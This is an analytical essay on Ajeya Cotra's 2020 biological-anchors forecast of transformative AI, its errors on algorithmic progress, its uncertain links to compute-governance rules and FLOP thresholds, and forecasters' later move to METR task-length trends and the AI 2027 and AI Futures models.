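Alexander claims that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the 2020 report very close, and a test on the medium-horizon anchor strongly supports him. Under the same assumptions as in the earlier worked example, the lines cross in 2032 instead of 2042 if the requirement falls threefold a year rather than halving every two years.

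But Cotra also limited the total gain from better algorithms. If the limit is 1,000-fold, developers improving algorithms threefold a year reach it in 2026, and further gains come only from bigger budgets and cheaper chips. The lines then cross in 2046, the same year as at her slower pace. Getting an early date from her model requires raising both the rate and the limit.

Cotra wrote that, of the four parts of her model, "I have spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress". Her main source, Hernandez and Brown, found that the compute needed to train an image classifier to a fixed accuracy had halved about every 16 months. They also reported that the running time of commercial software on a standard set of optimisation problems had halved about every 13 months from 1996 to 2017. The only other systematic study Cotra knew of was Katja Grace's 2013 study of six fields. Cotra did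 not examine it in detail and relied on Christiano, who thought it was consistent with halving times between 13 and 36 months.

She then lengthened these times to between 24 and 42 months, depending on the anchor. All the studies covered narrow problems with clear benchmarks, which many researchers could work on directly. Nobody could work directly on a transformative model because none existed, so she expected it to benefit indirectly from improvements made for other purposes. It might also need separate advances in vision, language and motor control. These were sensible reasons, though she expected some readers to adjust in the other direction.

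Cotra's cautious adjustment to the halving time for training compute requirements delayed the forecast by only a few years. The unadjusted 16 months gives 2038 for the medium-horizon anchor, still well after 2032. A threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency means a halving time of under eight months, shorter than any she listed.

David Schneider-Joseph pointed out in the comments on Astral Codex Ten, though, that her main source, Hernandez and Brown, had also found much shorter halving times on other tasks, from 25 days to six months. Most of these were harder tasks on which researchers used transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. The 25-day figure is too fast to extrapolate, since it implies a gain of about 25,000-fold a year. But a six-month halving time implies a fourfold yearly gain, which is above Epoch AI's present estimate.

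### How firm the threefold figure is

Alexander attributes the range to differences in how hard the problems are. He says matching AlexNet was an easy target for which researchers had already found most of the savings, while the leading models work on problems with plenty of room to improve. A reader of Astral Codex Ten asked whether progress on the hard problems would also slow once researchers had worked through them. Alexander said he did not know, but he expected diminishing returns if the task is to reach a fixed level of ability with less compute, and perhaps not if it is to keep pushing the frontier.

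The statistical uncertainty is large too. Epoch AI's interval for language models is a gain of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. Combined with 3.6-fold annual growth in physical compute, these rates close the gap of twelve orders of magnitude between 2029 and 2035. Even a 1.8-fold gain is faster than Cotra assumed. For image classifiers, the slow end of the interval is a halving of required compute every 25 months, which is just inside her range, so the vision data alone do not show that she was wrong.

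Crox listed errors that understate algorithmic progress and others that overstate it. Transformers beat older designs at today's scale but do worse at small scale, so comparing small models misses part of the gain. Many efficiency gains come from tuning one family of models and do not carry over to the next. For his slowest scenario, he cut algorithmic progress to 1.5-fold a year because some critics think Epoch AI's method counts gains from larger models as algorithmic progress.

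Treating three as a constant is also a problem because, in Crox's version of the model, algorithms improve that fast because research effort more than doubles every year. Several readers of Alexander's post made the related point that the release of ChatGPT brought money and people into the field on a scale nobody had reason to expect in 2020. If that inflow slows, algorithmic progress should slow too, and progress from 2020 to 2025 may turn out to have been unusually fast.

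### Computation that the model leaves out

Since 2024, much of the improvement in AI models has come from two sources other than larger training runs. Models now reason at length before they answer, which takes computation with every use, and developers use reinforcement learning to reward reasoning that ends in a correct answer. A model that spends a hundred times longer on each question may do far better on hard ones with no change in its training compute.

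Alexander noticed that the length of tasks AI could complete began to rise faster around 2024. He thought the change was too small to matter on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude, and doubted that it was the kind of new paradigm Yudkowsky had predicted. Yudkowsky replied on Astral Codex Ten that it was exactly the sort of thing he had meant. He said that he and Christiano had argued in the 2010s about whether developers would keep training AI to imitate human work, and that he had told Christiano they would train it on whatever reasoning reached the right answer. He said he had left this out of his 2021 essay to avoid advertising the idea.

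That is one side's memory of a private conversation, so outsiders cannot give it much weight. The essay is better evidence, and in it Yudkowsky wrote that quite a small advance within deep learning would break the forecast if it reduced the computation needed by more than a halving every two years would. Alexander said he had read the essay as predicting something bigger, and he edited his post slightly.

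The threefold figure leaves out the gains from this later training. Crox thought that if those gains are large and lasting, total algorithmic progress might be nearer tenfold a year. At that rate the twelve orders of magnitude would take under eight years, and a corrected model would no longer match a date around 2030. Developers may instead have got a one-off jump, because they had spent almost nothing on this kind of reinforcement learning before and could scale it up very quickly. The evidence does not yet show which is the case.

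### Where the algorithms of 2020 stood

Schneider-Joseph raised a second point, about the starting level of algorithms rather than how fast they improve. Alexander had not heard it before and shared it in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*.

Cotra started from the judgement that the algorithms of 2020 were about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, give or take one. Schneider-Joseph objected that most of the comparisons behind this figure, such as dialysis machines with kidneys, have nothing to do with machine learning in 2020, so someone using them in 2000 or 2040 would have arrived at nearly the same number.

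The faster algorithms improve, the more it matters which year's algorithms the comparison describes. Suppose it describes those of 2015 or 2025 rather than 2020. If compute requirements halve every two and a half years, the five-year error is 0.6 orders of magnitude, comfortably within Cotra's margin. If they fall threefold a year, it is 2.4 orders of magnitude, more than twice her margin. Correcting the rate, as Alexander did, therefore makes the starting level much less trustworthy, and nobody knows in which direction it is wrong.

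Alexander replied that Cotra had also compared AI systems with animals that have similar numbers of neurons, and that this comparison does give some evidence about a particular year. He still asked in the open thread whether everyone had missed the problem.

### Did the answer come first?

In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, the AI researcher Richard Ngo offered another explanation, that the conclusion may have been "more or less already written by social pressures and vibes". If Cotra had started with a higher rate of algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else until the date looked reasonable again. Ngo said he meant ordinary motivated reasoning, not deceit, and that he did not know which explanation was closer to the truth.

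Ngo's evidence was that Cotra and Carlsmith both later revised their estimates in the direction that opinion around them was moving. Cotra had attributed her revision mostly to further thought and conversation and little to events, so in principle it could have gone either way. Ngo conceded that both revisions predated the largest shift in opinion, which came with ChatGPT.

Alexander answered that Cotra had very little freedom, because there was only one study to use and her other inputs turned out roughly right. Ngo replied that Cotra's update had made about five changes that shortened the timeline, none of them a plain increase in algorithmic progress. In 2020, a reasonable version of the model could therefore have given an earlier date. The faster halving times in Hernandez and Brown's own paper also support this. This doesn't show that Cotra steered her estimate towards 2050. Her spending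 forecast seemed extravagant to many people at the time but proved accurate, which is evidence that she didn't.

Hindsight also makes Alexander's diagnosis look more clear-cut than it is. Many single changes bring a model like this to the early 2030s. Crox's lower compute requirement alone moved Davidson's date further than the faster trends did, so the requirement could equally well be called the one mistake. The 2030 date that the corrected model matches is itself an opinion about the future. When a reader asked how Alexander could list Davidson's 2043 forecast as a failure with the date still 17 years off, he agreed that this was a judgement call.

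### Which critics the data favour

Hobbhahn's criticisms fit the measured trends best. He objected that Cotra used a single value for each trend, and he expected algorithms to improve faster than she assumed, though Alexander notes that Hobbhahn had two more years of data. If the halving time for algorithmic progress is between five months and three years, and the total gain has no limit, the medium-horizon crossing falls between 2029 and 2048. A forecast that included this range would have given transformative AI by 2030 a probability above 8%.

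The blogger nostalgebraist was wrong about his main point, that the forecast depended on Moore's law. Chip prices have moved roughly as Cotra expected, and larger budgets and better algorithms have supplied most of the growth. In an aside, he did point out that the report's estimate of algorithmic progress rested on one paper about image classifiers, and he complained that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong things. He took this as one more reason to distrust the numbers, but did not expect the error to bring the forecast date forward.

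Yudkowsky said that Cotra's median of 2050 was too late, and the data support him on the direction of the error. They give less support to his view that compute comparisons are uninformative, because progress since 2020 has largely followed compute, and fairly smoothly. Cotra, Shulman and Christiano were more accurate on this point. Karnofsky's reading of Cotra's median as a soft upper bound has also held up well.

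The weights on the anchors, which critics attacked, now matter less to the forecast date. The short-horizon and long-horizon medians are seven orders of magnitude apart, a gap of about 18 years at 2.5-fold annual growth but only about seven years at 10.7-fold.

Measurements of inputs cannot settle the two disagreements about the requirement. Kokotajlo thought the requirement was far too high, and Crox's figure of 2e32 FLOP would support him if the 2.5% guess behind it is sound. Lin doubted that the architectures of 2022 would scale to general intelligence. Developers have since scaled them a long way without reaching the limit she feared, but a system without general intelligence could have produced every number in the tables above.

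## From compute forecasts to compute governance

Governments now use training compute, the quantity at the centre of the 2020 report, to decide which AI models their rules cover. The European Union's threshold is 1e25 FLOP, and several American rules have used 1e26. Researchers call such rules, along with other oversight of AI through its chips, compute governance. The documents support a link between compute forecasts and compute rules, but not the conclusion that the forecasts led to the rules, even though some of the same people worked on both.

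### Heim's series on transformative AI and compute

Lennart Heim, an electrical engineer by training, published the four-part *Transformative AI and Compute* on the Effective Altruism Forum in September and October 2021. He spent about 300 hours on it during a summer fellowship at Stanford, partly to find out whether the subject suited him. He later co-wrote several of the main papers on regulating compute.

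Heim cites the 2020 report often, and always for forecasting. He treats Cotra's anchors as "compute milestones", amounts of computation known to have produced intelligence at least once. He reasoned that if developers pass the milestones and nothing transformative happens, they must be missing an algorithm. He also thought the milestones might give a kind of upper bound on the date of transformative AI, much as Karnofsky did that year. The second part presents Cotra's forecasts of chip prices and spending. Posting as lennart in a forum comment, Heim wrote that some of his ideas about why chips might get cheaper "stem from Cotra's appendices".

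Even without the 2020 report, though, his series would still make a case that compute drives AI progress. He began with OpenAI's 2018 study *AI and Compute* and extended its data to 57 systems. He also relied on the computer scientist Rich Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argues that general methods that can use more computation have repeatedly beaten systems built on human knowledge. And he cited a 2016 survey that asked AI researchers how much progress AI would have made if computing costs had fallen only fivefold over the previous decade instead of twentyfold. The median answer was half as much.

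In a few sentences, Heim moved from measuring compute to regulating it. He reasoned that developers can change an algorithm or a dataset in many ways, some of which might make a system safer, but can only use more compute or less, and using more tends to produce systems that are more capable and potentially less safe. So he doubted that compute could make an AI system safe, but thought that controlling who gets it might help. In the third part, he reported more agreement on restricting compute for "less cautious actors" than on other goals in AI governance. He credited Markus Anderljung and Alexis Carlier, who had written on the subject earlier in 2021, with observing that compute is easier to govern than talent, ideas or data. He also expected governments to tighten export restrictions on AI hardware, and perhaps to classify it as weapons within decades. Within a year, the United States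 imposed sweeping controls on chip sales to China.

This reasoning does not require a median of 2050. The 2020 report added a reason to think that enough compute could lead to transformative systems, not just better image classifiers. Heim's *Transformative AI and compute reading list* puts compute governance and compute-based forecasting under separate headings, which suggests that he saw them as two uses of the same knowledge.

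### Open Philanthropy's policy ideas

In 2020, Luke Muehlhauser complained that he often could not tell whether a policy would help. In April 2023 he was more willing to take positions, and he published *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* on the foundation's website, stressing that the opinions were his own.

*Ideas for regulating AI safety* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reproduces a list of policy ideas. The first is to control exports of the most advanced AI models, which the government could identify by their compute budget. One example of a threshold is as much compute as $1 billion could buy at the time. The second is to require security features on cutting-edge chips.

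At the prices Cotra assumed for 2023, about 2e17 FLOP per dollar, the $1 billion in Muehlhauser's example would buy about 2e26 FLOP. Six months later, the White House set its threshold at half that, 1e26 FLOP. The 2020 report's median compute requirement is hundreds of millions of times larger, so the report is an unlikely source for the threshold.

Muehlhauser thought that the United States generally over-regulates and that most people underrate the benefits of rapid innovation. But he considered ambitious regulation warranted when half the experts on a technology see a reasonable chance of an "extremely bad" outcome such as human extinction. His case for regulating AI therefore depends on how bad experts think it could be, and a reader can accept it without any view on when transformative AI will arrive.

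### Verifying training runs

Rules about compute do little unless someone can check who follows them. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, whose title refers to a DeepMind language model, Shavit (2023) proposed a way for governments to check large training runs by companies and by each other. He based it on nuclear inspection. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs, so inspectors have to find out how a country used them. AI chips pose a similar problem because the same hardware can train harmful and useful models.

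In Shavit's scheme, each data-centre chip occasionally saves a copy of the part of the neural network in its memory. The chip's owner keeps a record of every training run, including the data and settings. Inspectors pick chips at random and work with the owner to check securely that the recorded training would have produced the saved copies. Governments also track chips from the factory so nobody can build up a hidden stock.

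The number of chips to inspect depends on the size of the run that the inspectors want to catch:

Chips to inspect = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − q)

Here p is the desired probability of catching the run, and q is the chance that one randomly chosen chip carries evidence of it. Suppose a company owns a million chips, and inspectors want a 90% chance of catching a run of 1e26 FLOP that takes 90 days. At the chip speed and 25% utilisation used earlier to estimate training costs, the run occupies about 52,000 chips. If each chip saves a copy once a month on average, 95% of those chips will hold at least one, so q is about 4.9%. The inspectors would have to check 46 chips, or about 470 for a run of 1e25 FLOP.

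Algorithmic progress shrinks the training runs worth catching, and Shavit suggested that governments could respond by tightening enforcement. If efficiency improves threefold a year, inspectors need to roughly triple the number of inspections each year to keep catching equally capable models. Eventually the runs become small enough to do on older or consumer chips that the scheme does not track.

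Shavit did not cite the 2020 report. He relied on research into scaling laws, Sutton's essay and Tim Hwang's 2018 paper *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*. He thought regulators should choose thresholds based on what the resulting models can do, and he warned that scaling laws could not yet predict those capabilities reliably. His proposal shares one assumption with Cotra's model, that the most advanced AI will keep requiring very large training runs, and he acknowledged that researchers disagree intensely about this.

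### Why chips are easier to regulate than ideas

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) made the fullest case for compute governance. Its 19 co-authors included researchers at OpenAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, where Heim then worked. The paper argued that compute is unusually important to advanced AI and unusually easy to govern. As evidence of its importance, the paper cited the growth of training compute by a factor of 350 million in 13 years and the reliable gains that developers got from it. It attributed the ease of governing compute to four properties.

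| Property of compute | Evidence for it | What could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Detectable | A cluster of 20,000 leading chips draws more than 25 megawatts | Training spread over many sites; hidden data centres |
| Excludable | Whoever holds a chip can cut off its users | Smuggling and other evasion |
| Quantifiable | Inspectors can count chips, and each has a known speed | No full standard yet for counting a model's training compute |
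| Made by few firms | One company, ASML, builds the machines that print the most advanced chips | Countries building their own supply chains |

Two people cannot use the same chip's capacity at the same moment, but anyone who has downloaded a paper or a dataset can copy it at almost no cost. The American government tried to restrict an encryption algorithm called RSA in the 1970s and failed. In 80,000 Hours' *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* (2023), Heim gave this difference between chips and the other ingredients of AI as a reason for concentrating on supercomputers.

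Sastry and colleagues also explained why a government might regulate how developers train a model as well as how people use it. Running one copy of a model takes little compute, so regulators would struggle to find every copy, especially after a theft. Some harms also don't depend on the scale of use, since a model would only have to design a dangerous virus once.

"Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" cites the 2020 report, along with Davidson's takeoff work and Epoch AI's direct approach, as an example of how policymakers might use information about compute to forecast what AI will be able to do. The four properties that make compute governable do not depend on such forecasts. A government can count chips and find data centres even if it expects transformative AI in 2100 or never.

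A forecast matters more for judging how long compute governance will work. If efficiency improves threefold a year for ten years, a model that took 1e26 FLOP to train would then take about 1.7e21, which one or two of today's best gaming graphics cards could supply in a year. Chip production may also become less concentrated, particularly if export controls encourage China to build its own industry. Someone who expects the danger in the next decade should therefore value control over chips more than someone who expects it in 2050. By this argument, a median forecast near 2050 is a reason to doubt that compute governance will still work when it is most needed, and the case for it got stronger as forecasters moved their dates earlier.

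### Where the legal thresholds came from

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 brought a compute threshold into American policy. Developers had to tell the government about models trained with more than 1e26 operations, or 1e23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and share the results of safety tests. The order also covered computing clusters capable of more than 1e20 operations a second. A cluster of that speed could finish a 1e26 run in under 12 days at full capacity.

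| Rule | Threshold (FLOP or operations) | Main effect above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 1e26 | Report training and safety tests | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 1e25 | Presumption of "systemic risk", with duties to test and reduce it | Duties began in August 2025 |
| US AI Diffusion Framework, 2025 | 1e26 | Limits on exporting models | The Commerce Department dropped it in May 2025 |
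| California's frontier AI law, 2025 | 1e26 | Safety plans and incident reports, with the fullest duties on large companies | Took effect in January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | 1e26 | Safety plans and incident reports | Takes effect in January 2027 |

Policymakers appear to have set these thresholds by looking at existing models. Sastry and colleagues noted that no publicly known model had reached 1e26 FLOP when they wrote, and described that threshold as designed to capture future developments. The European Commission said its lower threshold captured the most advanced models of the time, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at around 2e25 FLOP. The thresholds differ by a factor of ten, about a year and a half of growth in the largest training runs, so the choice was mainly between covering the current generation of models and waiting for the next.

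A regulator who used Cotra's curve to decide when models become worth watching would have had little reason to start at 1e26 FLOP. If efficiency tripled each year, 1e26 FLOP in 2023 was equivalent to about 3e27 in 2020. That is below the median of her lowest anchor, 1e28, and more than seven orders of magnitude below her overall median. But Cotra was estimating the compute needed for AI that transforms the economy, and a much weaker model might help someone build a weapon.

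In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that also used the 1e26 threshold, objecting that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. Legislators kept the threshold in a less strict bill, which he signed a year later.

### Other routes to the same idea

People were connecting compute with policy before Cotra shared her draft. Sastry and colleagues credit Hwang's 2018 paper as among the first to highlight compute's importance for governance. Later writers started from the graph of exponential growth in OpenAI's *AI and Compute*, published the same year.

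The Georgetown think tank CSET is another source. Saif Khan wrote an introduction to AI chips there in April 2020, which Heim recommended. In August, a month before Cotra's post on LessWrong, Ben Buchanan published *The AI Triad*, which explained AI to national security officials as a product of data, algorithms and compute. Both men later worked on technology policy in the Biden administration. If Open Philanthropy influenced American chip policy, it more plausibly did so through its founding grant to CSET than through the 2020 report, though the policy might have been the same without the money.

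The Commerce Department also had an older motive for the export controls of October 2022, which was to keep advanced chips from helping China develop weapons or commit human rights abuses. Sastry and colleagues describe the controls as an effort to slow a rival's technological progress, especially its military progress. Governments restricted sales of strategic goods to rivals long before anyone forecast transformative AI, and a defence official who thought that idea absurd could still support these controls.

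The 2020 report probably influenced who chose to work on compute. Heim used it when deciding whether to work on the subject, and then worked on Epoch AI's study of training compute, the 2024 governance paper and an analysis of thresholds. His published reasons for regulation don't depend on the report, and it is unclear whether he would have chosen another field without it.

### Objections to compute thresholds

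Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, objected in 2024 that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her as calling fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". It also describes several ways around them. A developer can train a small model to imitate a large one, which takes much less compute, or adapt an existing model with further training, which typically uses less than 1% of the original training compute. California's law counts such later training towards the threshold, but an extra 1% will push very few models over it.

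A fixed threshold also covers more models every year as developers spend more. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects a median of 165 models above 1e25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 1e26. Regulators might not have the staff to supervise that many.

These two complaints call for opposite changes to the threshold. A threshold meant to catch every model with a given dangerous ability should fall as algorithms improve, while one meant to catch only the few most advanced models should rise as training runs grow. If algorithms improve threefold a year and the largest runs grow fivefold, a threshold of 1e26 in 2023 should have fallen to about 4e24 by 2026 under the first aim and risen to about 1e28 under the second. A legislature therefore has to decide which models it is worried about before it picks a number.

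*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that users could raise a model below the threshold to the level of models above it by letting it reason for longer. This effect is limited because methods for using extra computation eventually stop helping. Someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual computation might waste most of it. But computation at the time of use is hard to count in the law, because it depends on what each user does, and the developer cannot know that when it trains the model. Training compute can also fall while ability rises, as Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 suggests.

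Defenders answer that a threshold only has to identify which models deserve a closer look. Heim and Leonie Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), called thresholds "one tool among many" and considered it misguided to ask whether capability thresholds are better. A regulator can measure compute cheaply and estimate it before training starts, then test the models that exceed the threshold. This answers the complaint that compute is an imprecise measure of danger well, but it helps less with a dangerous model that stays below the threshold, because the regulator would never test it.

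Heim and Koessler thought that effective compute was a highly promising alternative. Cotra projected this quantity in 2020, so a law based on it would be closer to her model than any current law. Regulators would also face her hardest measurement problem, estimating algorithmic progress. The two ends of Epoch AI's range for algorithmic progress in language models would give estimates of the same model's effective compute that differ by a factor of 25 after three years, more than the difference between the European and American thresholds.

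## How task-length and benchmark trends replaced compute anchors

While governments were writing compute thresholds into law, forecasters were dropping the biological part of Cotra's method. By 2026, several prominent AI timelines relied on measurements of what AI systems could do. Cotra herself took the first steps in August 2022, when she moved her median for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040.

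### Cotra's 2022 update

Cotra now put the chance of transformative AI at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. The table compares when each of her two forecasts reaches a given probability.

| Probability of transformative AI | Year in the 2020 forecast | Year in the 2022 update |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 2032 | about 2026 |
| 15% | 2036 | 2030 |
| 50% | about 2050 | about 2040 |
| 60% | about 2064 | 2050 |

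She listed her reasons roughly in order of importance, starting with what a transformative model has to do. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. She now thought automating most machine learning research would be enough. If the field needed ten more years to learn how to build an AI scientist, AI researchers who made it ten times faster would cut that to one year. Automating one field should also be easier than automating all of them, so the model could be smaller.

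This weakened her case for long horizon lengths. She had favoured them mainly because she thought a transformative model would need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. By 2022 she had decided that the first transformative models might not need this ability, though she had seen little evidence that the compute required to train it had fallen. Coding models trained on short tasks and huge amounts of existing code might greatly speed up AI research without it. She therefore gave explicit weight to the compute needed just to scale a language model up to roughly the size of a brain, with a horizon length of about one second.

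Her other changes were smaller. She had underestimated by a factor of nearly ten how much computation a dollar bought in 2020, which makes a difference of about two and a half years in her model. She accepted that profitable AI would attract more research spending, and that AI might do some of the research itself. In 2020 she had allowed a 20% chance that scaling up existing methods would not produce a transformative model, and two more years of progress made her slightly more confident that it would. AI systems had also beaten forecasters' expectations on several benchmarks.

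The list did not correct for algorithmic progress, which later turned out to be Cotra's largest error. A reader of her post asked whether she still assumed that efficiency doubled every two and a half years, since newer data apparently suggested that it doubled every year.

Another reader questioned the main argument, saying that AI research depends so heavily on computation for experiments that a large supply of AI researchers would not speed it up many times over. Others found it odd that the probabilities rise by almost four percentage points a year from 2036 to 2040 and then by only one point a year until 2050. Cotra replied that spending on training could climb quickly only while it was still low, and that by the 2040s developers would already be spending tens of billions of dollars. Her forecast therefore still depended on how much compute developers could afford, even though she had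 become less interested in the brain.

She doubted that the change mattered much for decisions. In theory it meant moving money from other risks to AI, but the foundation already wanted to spend more on AI than it had the staff to evaluate. She expected mainly to be less sheepish about urgency when recruiting people to work on AI safety. She also listed two opposing biases. A big revision might make her earlier forecast look unreasonable, but most of her friends already believed in short timelines and rarely told her that hers were too short.

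The median still got most of the attention. Stein-Perlman (2022) announced the update on the Effective Altruism Forum under the title *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*. A commenter suggested adding the 15% chance of TAI by 2030 to the title so that readers wouldn't think there was nothing to worry about until 2040.

### From horizon length to "t-AGI"

Cotra used horizon length to estimate how much compute training would take, while the AI researcher Richard Ngo used task length to describe what a finished system could do. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), Ngo called a system a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task. A one-second AGI would have to answer trivia questions, recognise objects and tell whether a sentence is grammatical. A one-month AGI would have to outdo people at work such as writing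 large software applications or founding companies.

Under this definition, AGI is a matter of degree, and a forecaster can ask how quickly t is growing. Ngo also predicted that for a little under three years the best humans would remain better than neural networks at writing novels and at robustly pursuing a plan over several days, but that a neural network would have proved at least one new theorem by then.

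One reader pointed out a problem with measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human. A leading string theorist can give a good answer in one second to a question that would stump almost anyone else, because the theorist has decades of learning to draw on. The reader suggested comparing AI with people who start a task knowing only what is widely available online. Researchers ran into the same problem when they began taking measurements.

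### How METR measures a time horizon

METR turned the idea into a statistic in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines an AI model's time horizon as the length of tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long those tasks take skilled humans.

They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out a file or completing a word of code, take a person a few seconds. One task that takes a person about an hour is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, and one that takes eight hours is to make a financial testing tool run 30 times faster. A program scores every task.

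METR then timed skilled people on the tasks, using more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. Its researchers estimated the times for 21 tasks themselves. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long.

Each AI model tried each task about eight times. Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to the results:

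Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%. The table shows what the curve implies for OpenAI's o3, which had a time horizon of about 110 minutes. It assumes that the model's 80% horizon is one-fifth of its 50% horizon, which is in the middle of the range that Kwa and colleagues found.

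| Time the task takes a person | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 11 minutes | 88% |
| 22 minutes | 80% |
| 110 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 22% |

Finally, they plotted the logarithm of each model's time horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. The horizon had grown from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3, doubling every 207 days (95% interval: 166 to 240 days). Among models released in 2024, it doubled every 143 days. The longer trend implies a one-month horizon (167 working hours) around the middle of 2029.

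Kwa and colleagues trusted the slope more than any single model's estimated horizon. If the sampled tasks were unusually easy, every model's horizon would be overestimated by a similar factor, which would raise the line without changing its slope much.

METR was less sure how well the results apply to ordinary work. Models did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those without clear feedback, though their performance on these tasks improved at about the same rate. Contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than maintainers to fix problems in METR's own software. One fix took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. The models' success rates matched the contractors' times better than the maintainers', so a two-hour horizon means two hours of work for a skilled newcomer.

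### Two horizons with different jobs

In the 2020 report, horizon length describes the training examples, and nobody could observe the value a transformative model would need. METR's time horizon measures what a model can do after training, in units of human working time, and its calculation does not use compute.

The two can differ greatly for the same model. Developers trained GPT-4 mainly to predict the next word, a task with a horizon length of about a second, but its time horizon was about four minutes. Skills learned on short examples carried over to tasks more than 200 times longer. Cotra had listed this kind of transfer in 2020 as a reason that the horizon length needed in training might be short. METR's measurements are therefore evidence about her largest uncertainty, and on the whole they support her shorter anchors. They don't settle the question, because by 2025 developers were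 also training models on longer tasks.

Kwa and colleagues cite the 2020 report twice. In their discussion of related work, they credit Ngo with proposing human time as a yardstick for AI and write that Carlsmith and Cotra had discussed "similar concepts". In an appendix, they describe the biological anchors framework as relating training compute to the "effective horizon length" of tasks. They also thank Cotra for reviewing their draft and Karnofsky for substantial feedback.

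Kwa and colleagues' citations show that they knew the biological anchors report and saw a resemblance, but give no sign that their method came from it. They trace their statistics to item response theory, which psychologists use to estimate a person's ability and the difficulty of test questions together.

### AI 2027

Forecasters soon built on METR's result. Kokotajlo, who had argued in 2021 that Cotra's compute requirement was too high, left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, his collaborators included Eli Lifland, whom the research organisation RAND ranked first in its forecasting programme. In April 2025 they published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI automates AI research within a few years.

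Their timelines forecast was for a "superhuman coder", an AI that matches the best programmer at an AI company, works 30 times faster and runs as 30 copies for each programmer the company employs. They used two methods. "Time horizon extension" extended METR's trend to the task length a superhuman coder would need, allowing for AI speeding up research along the way. "Benchmarks and gaps" forecast when AI would reach top scores on a set of research engineering tests, then estimated how much longer it would take to get a superhuman coder.

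With middle settings, the first method gave January 2027 if each doubling of the time horizon was easier than the last, and September 2028 if doublings continued at a steady pace. Neither method used a biological anchor. Lifland distrusted the results enough to keep his own median at 2030.

### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the group replaced this forecast with a larger one. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) includes a history of forecasting from Moravec and Kurzweil through Cotra and Davidson to Epoch AI's GATE. Lifland, Kokotajlo and their co-authors thought these compute-based forecasts had a surprisingly good record, but wrote that by 2025 the trend in AI's benchmark performance was better evidence about the compute requirement "than comparisons to the human brain".

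Their main milestone was the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace all of a leading AI company's programmers. The model combines METR's trend with effective compute. In a simplified example, AI can now reliably do one-hour tasks, and an Automated Coder must reliably do tasks of one working year, or 2,000 hours, which is about 11 doublings. If time horizons double every four months while effective compute grows twelvefold a year, each doubling takes 0.36 orders of magnitude of effective compute, so an Automated Coder requires about four orders of magnitude more than developers use now. Cotra's median requirement was twelve orders of magnitude above the largest training run of 2019.

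At the present pace, effective compute grows by four orders of magnitude in 3.7 years, but this would take about ten years if growth fell to 2.5-fold a year. A straight line through METR's data cannot account for such a slowdown, which is the main reason to keep compute in the model. The model also lets AI speed up its own development, as Davidson's model did.

Changes to the model made its forecast much later than the one in *AI 2027*. With middle settings, it put the superhuman coder in December 2031, almost five years after the earlier date of January 2027. The largest change was a smaller effect from AI helping with research before full automation, which added about two years. The old model had left out the growing difficulty of finding new ideas and had a bug. Slower projected growth in compute and staff added about a year. Counting the computation that experiments need, which a reader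 of Cotra's 2022 update had raised as an objection, added another year.

People disagree about how much of this comes from Cotra's work. Someone who had followed Kokotajlo's work believed he saw it as building directly on hers, and recalled a 2022 talk in which he argued for ten-year timelines and said he stood on her shoulders. Another person in the same online discussion told Kokotajlo that his models obviously did not build on hers.

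The published model supports part of each view. It keeps effective compute and a threshold that growing inputs eventually reach, and Kokotajlo's group says it follows the earlier models in simulating the growth of training compute. It drops the six anchors and their weights, and in most of its simulations better software accounts for most of the progress. The group kept the structure of Cotra's forecast but replaced the number she had considered hardest to estimate.

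### Why forecasters preferred trends

Forecasters can check a benchmark trend within months. The AI Futures Project published its forecasting model at the end of December 2025 and revised the forecast on 2 April 2026, after METR had tested several new AI models. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to the middle of 2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to the middle of 2030. Both now thought that time horizons were doubling about every four months instead of every five and a half.

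In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, they compared the scenario's numerical predictions with what had happened, and by April they put real progress at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. They later conceded that they had been clearly wrong to predict that China's government would merge the country's AI projects by the middle of 2026.

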